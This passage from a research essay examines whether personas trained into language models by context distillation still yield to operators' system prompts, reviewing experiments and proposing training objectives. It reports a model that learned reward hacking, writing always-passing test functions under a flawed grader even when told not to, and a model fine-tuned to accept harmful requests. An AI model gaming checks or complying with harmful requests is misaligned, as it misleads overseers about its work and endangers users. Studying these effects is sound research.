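Both readings predict little change if an operator pastes in the original persona prompt, whether to strengthen the persona or without knowing that the model already has it. Under the replacement reading, the student should match its teacher exactly. Under the combined reading, it should match the original model given the same prompt twice, which would presumably behave much like the original model given it once.

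Bhargava and colleagues found that the prompt's effect grew instead. Prompting the student again with instructions often produced sizable accuracy gains over the original prompted model. Prompting it again with worked examples also produced gains on three of six benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the re-prompted student scored 1.4 points above the 79.6 percent that Meta had published for the original model. On the ASDiv word problems it reached 80.2 percent, a gain of 0.7 points, although the examples had originally added only 0.2.

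The gains with worked examples are small. The GSM8K comparison uses Meta's figure, though Bhargava and colleagues say they used the same examples and setup. The instruction results are more relevant to personas, but a stronger effect could turn a character into a caricature, as with prompt pursuit.

Results for speakers in civic debates point to a smaller effect. *Point of Order* varied how much persona information the system prompt contained. Models without fine-tuning needed the detailed prompt to keep a speaker's identity, while fine-tuned models kept it with a simplified prompt. The full prompt still gave competitive results, though the paper suggests that an overly detailed prompt may conflict with the style the model learned in training.

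The two findings are compatible because the studies score models differently. The civic-debate tests measure how closely a model resembles a real speaker, so exaggeration lowers its score, while on an instruction-following task a stronger effect can only raise it. Persona fidelity is closer to the civic-debate case.

Askell and colleagues tried a milder version, adding a short sample of the persona rather than the whole prompt. They first compared two ways of training their 14-conversation prompt into a model. They tested the results on about 200 items they had written, on which a model had to choose the better of two replies. Context distillation did better than ordinary fine-tuning on the conversations. When they put two conversations between a human and the assistant before each test item, the fine-tuned model improved enough to remove most of distillation's advantage.

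This is probably because fine-tuning on the conversations doesn't put the model in the middle of one, as their counting experiment illustrates, and the two samples give it the start of one. The distilled model already behaves as though it had just read the conversations, so it has less to gain from the samples.

For a developer choosing a training method, cheaper fine-tuning may work nearly as well as distillation if every operator will include a few lines of dialogue in the persona's voice. However, the bank's prompt starts a different kind of conversation, which the experiment did not test. The models in the experiment were also plain text predictors with no prior training as assistants, so a modern chat model might respond differently to two sample conversations.

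### Instructions that have nothing to do with the persona

Many operator prompts set a task, such as sorting emails, without repeating or contradicting the persona. The question is whether the distilled prompt interferes with that task.

Bhargava and colleagues distilled the worked examples for each of six benchmarks into a separate student. They then gave each student the examples for every benchmark in turn, including its own, and measured its accuracy in all 36 combinations. A student distilled with mathematics examples might, for instance, receive examples of science questions. Accuracy fell by at most 3.4 percent.

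The researchers had expected some loss, because the distilled examples act as a distracting prompt that the student can't ignore. On the replacement reading, the loss is an error. On the combined reading, it might be faithful, since the original model could lose just as much with both sets of examples in its context, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

The test is also easy because the two prompts hardly conflict. Both instruct the model to reason through a problem and then give an answer, whereas the bank's instructions and the humorous persona place conflicting demands on the same sentence.

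Ye and colleagues tested whether distillation weakens a model's general ability to follow instructions. They tested the students that had learned notes on mathematics or simple games. In some runs the researchers had picked the notes at random, and in others they had picked the set that helped most on validation problems. They used IF-Eval, a benchmark of requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a word to avoid. Under the strict scoring they chose, a reply counts only if it meets every condition. The table adds four settings to the mathematics result given earlier.

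| What the notes were about | Student | Before training | Ordinary distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (random notes) | Qwen3-8B | 81.3 | 81.2 | 81.7 |
| Frozen Lake (random notes) | Qwen3-1.7B | 67.3 | 65.1 | 67.1 |
| Frozen Lake (best notes) | Qwen3-1.7B | 67.3 | 65.4 | 66.7 |
| Sokoban (best notes) | Qwen3-4B | 82.8 | 82.3 | 82.4 |

The only losses of about 2 points were on Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a small grid without falling into a hole, in the smallest model with ordinary distillation. On-policy distillation kept every score within 0.6 points of the original. A plausible reason is that the student trains on text it wrote itself, so training is less likely to change its habits in other tasks.

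The difference between on-policy training and ordinary distillation was larger with a system prompt. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model learned from a 7-billion-parameter teacher that had guidelines for spotting hateful text in its prompt. The researchers tested the student on medical questions, which the guidelines don't cover. Its accuracy stayed about the same after on-policy training but fell roughly 4 points after ordinary distillation.

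None of these experiments distilled a persona, and IF-Eval puts its conditions in the user's message rather than in a system prompt. A persona could interfere more than game notes do, because it affects every reply. Maiya and colleagues trained one persona to be impulsive and jump to conclusions, which seems poorly suited to an operator that wants a ten-step checklist. They expect character training to affect ability only when traits refer to intelligence or to following instructions, but their five benchmarks score the probabilities of fixed answers, so they can't show whether a model follows a format.

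### A trained default against a direct order

The clearest numbers on a conflict between training and an operator's instructions come from ordinary fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, with no system prompt in the training data. They then tested it with one system prompt that told it to refuse such requests and another that told it to accept them. The table shows the percentage of requests each model accepted.

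| Model | No system prompt | Told to refuse | Told to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 0.0 | 76.1 |
| Fine-tuned to accept | 100.0 | 26.2 | 100.0 |

Instructing the model to refuse removed about three-quarters of its trained behavior. Similarly, the original model, which was trained to refuse, still refused in about 24 percent of cases when instructed to accept. So a system prompt can move a model far from its default behavior without fully overriding it.

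For the bank, the equivalent would be a student that keeps a formal tone in most replies and jokes in the rest. The numbers don't transfer directly, because accepting a harmful request is a single yes-or-no behavior that training had pushed to 100 percent. The experiment also had no prompted teacher to compare against. If the original Qwen accepted 26 percent of requests with both prompts in its context, the fine-tuned model would fit the combined reading perfectly.

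In another experiment by the same researchers, forbidding a behavior had no visible effect. They trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and used a flawed grader that accepted any test function the model wrote for itself. The model learned to cheat by writing a function that always passed. It cheated in 49.8 percent of its answers under the system prompt used in training, which described it as a programmer, and in 53.6 percent under a system prompt that forbade the trick. Both figures varied by about 8 points between runs, so the difference is probably due to chance.

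The contrast may arise because the model can easily recognize a harmful request before it starts replying, but has to recognize its own cheating as it writes. If so, an operator could change a persona's name more easily than a diffuse habit such as teasing or pessimism, because the model may not recognize its own sentence as something the operator ruled out.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to locate where a fine-tuned model stores a trained behavior. At one layer, they replaced the model's activations with those of the original model on the same input, either at the tokens of the system prompt or at the few tokens that mark the start of the assistant's reply. Replacing activations at the system prompt removed more of a behavior that appeared only under its training prompt, while replacing them at the start of the reply had the greater effect on a behavior that appeared under many prompts.

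The tokens that open a reply are the same whatever the operator writes, so a persona that depends on them would remain active under the bank's prompt. The bank's instructions would still affect the words that follow. The researchers present this as suggestive evidence, and they tested only goblin mentions and cheating in code, not a whole character.

Operators face a version of this problem even without a distilled persona, because the ordinary helpful assistant is also a product of training. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) argues that this training makes models resist instructions to be anything other than articulate, knowledgeable and accommodating. Its method, which needs no retraining, takes the difference between the model's next-token scores under the operator's prompt and under the default prompt, treats that difference as the operator's contribution, and multiplies it by a factor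 α.

Suppose, in an invented example, that the humorous student opens 80 percent of its replies with a joke, and the bank's prompt brings this down to 50 percent. In the simplest form of the method, the adjusted score is

default score + α × (score with the bank's prompt − default score)

At α = 1, the bank's prompt has its usual effect. The share of joking openings falls to 20 percent at α = 2 and to about 6 percent at α = 3.

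The researchers report gains of up to 8.5 points on IF-Eval and 45 points in refusal rate on OffTopicEval. They didn't use distilled personas, but the method doesn't depend on where the default came from. The operator would need access to the model's scores and the extra compute to run the model under two prompts. Amplification also strengthens everything else the bank's prompt changes, so a formal tone could become stiff.

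### The missing experiment

A direct test would distill a persona into a student model, add an operator's prompt that asks for a different character, and compare the student with the original model under the same prompts. No published study appears to have done this, although several come close.

Trained models mostly kept their personas in the break-character test, but this doesn't show how they would respond to an operator's instructions. Maiya and colleagues added the instructions to the user's message, so the test measures resistance to a user. They also told the model to stop acting, whereas an operator who writes "Use a formal tone" is asking for a particular manner.

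Their trait-ranking test is closer, because it does use a system prompt. It tells the trained model to adopt one of two traits, and sometimes neither suits its persona. A loving model might have to choose between "arrogant" and "pedantic". But the judge has to name one of the two traits, even if the model ignored the instruction and stayed gentle.

A small change would turn this into a test of operator control. The system prompt would name a single trait, and the judge would rate how strongly the reply shows that trait and how much of the trained persona remains. Running the original model through the same procedure with and without the constitution in its context would give T′ and B′.

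One version of the existing test, which tells the model to choose between the two traits at random, may already partly answer this question. A model that followed this instruction would pick every trait about equally often, so its Elo scores would be nearly equal. If a character-trained model's scores stay widely spread, and more widely than the original model's, then its trained preferences are overriding a system prompt. Maiya and colleagues have released the trained models, so other researchers could run either test without training anything.

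### Training a persona to yield

A developer doesn't have to leave the choice between the readings to chance. The ordinary objective covers only inputs with no system prompt, but a second term can cover inputs with one. For the replacement reading, the full objective would be

KL( P₀(y | c, x) ‖ P(y | x) ) + λ KL( P₀(y | c′, x) ‖ P(y | c′, x) )

averaged over user messages x and a varied collection of operator prompts c′. The number λ sets how much the second term counts. That term penalizes the student for behaving differently from the original model whenever an operator's prompt is present. For the combined reading, the developer would replace P₀(y | c′, x) in the second term with P₀(y | c, c′, x), so that the student learns from a teacher that has both prompts.

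Zhao and colleagues tested the reverse of the replacement objective. They wanted a behavior to appear only under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". They trained the behavior under that prompt and added a KL penalty that kept the model close to the original model when there was no system prompt. The table shows how often the behavior appeared, in percent, under the training prompt and on average under the other prompts.

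| Behavior and model | Training prompt, no penalty | Other prompts, no penalty | Training prompt, with penalty | Other prompts, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins, Qwen3-4B | 56.0 | 39.4 | 61.0 | 4.5 |
| Goblins, Llama 3.1 8B | 60.1 | 50.5 | 64.0 | 6.1 |
| Cheating in code, Qwen3-4B | 69.0 | 69.5 | 74.2 | 10.7 |
| Cheating in code, Llama 3.1 8B | 87.9 | 87.1 | 86.7 | 24.5 |

The penalty confined the behavior without weakening it much, and in most rows slightly strengthened it under its own prompt. The penalty also worked on prompts it never covered. Training on a replay of the original model's own replies had a similar effect, so a developer who can't compute the KL term could use this instead.

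A distilled persona is probably the harder case. The researchers' explanation is that all prompts share the model's default behavior, so the penalty that protected the default also protected behavior under other prompts. Distilling a persona without a prompt changes the default itself, and the student would have to learn to set the persona aside under thousands of possible operator prompts. A collection of a few hundred prompts may or may not be enough.

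The developer could avoid this by distilling the persona under a short system prompt and training the model to keep its original behavior without that prompt. An operator who replaced the short prompt would then get something close to the original model. But the persona would also be missing whenever someone forgot the prompt, and it may be shallower. Berczi and colleagues found that a Voldemort persona tied to a tag in the prompt identified with the character less firmly than one produced by plain fine-tuning.

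Operators sometimes fine-tune a model as well as prompting it, and an earlier change to the model's default behavior can affect how far the fine-tuned behavior spreads. Zhao and colleagues trained models on one behavior without a system prompt, then on another under a specific prompt. When the models learned the goblin habit first, sycophancy learned afterward spread further beyond its training prompt. The gap between its rate under that prompt and its average rate elsewhere shrank from 20.7 to 7.4 points. If a distilled persona has the same effect, a bank that trains its house style into the student under one prompt may find that style in its other products.

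### Which orders a persona should resist

Persona researchers often treat resistance to change as a sign of quality, and it is one when a customer tries to talk a bank's assistant out of its Clara persona. But the bank, as the operator, has a commercial reason to change the name and tone of a model it pays for, and a persona that resists everyone's changes would prevent that. Claude Haiku 4.5 would similarly disappoint a museum that wanted a Marie Curie guide, because it mostly stayed the usual assistant when a prompt gave it a character.

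A prompted model has some information for telling these cases apart, because the persona prompt, the operator's instructions and the customer's message are separate texts, and the chat format marks the customer's message as coming from the user. Distillation removes the persona prompt, including any statement about who may change the character. If the distillation prompts contain only user messages, the student is never trained to let an operator's instructions override the persona.

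Developers want some parts of a persona to resist an operator's instructions and others to yield, so the overall strength of its resistance doesn't show whether it behaves as they intended. The original Qwen model kept refusing some harmful requests when ordered to accept them, and most developers would want more of that resistance. The same resistance to instructions about jokes would be a defect. A persona prompt often contains both kinds of trait, such as gentle teasing and honesty about being an AI, and ordinary distillation trains them together on the same replies.

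The developer can write the distinction into the persona prompt before distilling it, with a clause saying that an operator may change the assistant's name, tone and humor but not its honesty or its refusal to cause harm. The teacher can then show the difference in its answers. Like any conditional clause, this one needs its own distillation prompts:

- operator prompts that ask for a permitted change, where the teacher complies
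- operator prompts that ask for a forbidden one, where it doesn't
- user messages that ask for a change the operator has ruled out

This is equivalent to combining the persona prompt with the operator's instructions, where the persona prompt says when to yield to them. The student should then call itself Clara and skip the jokes, but still tell customers who ask that they are talking to an AI.
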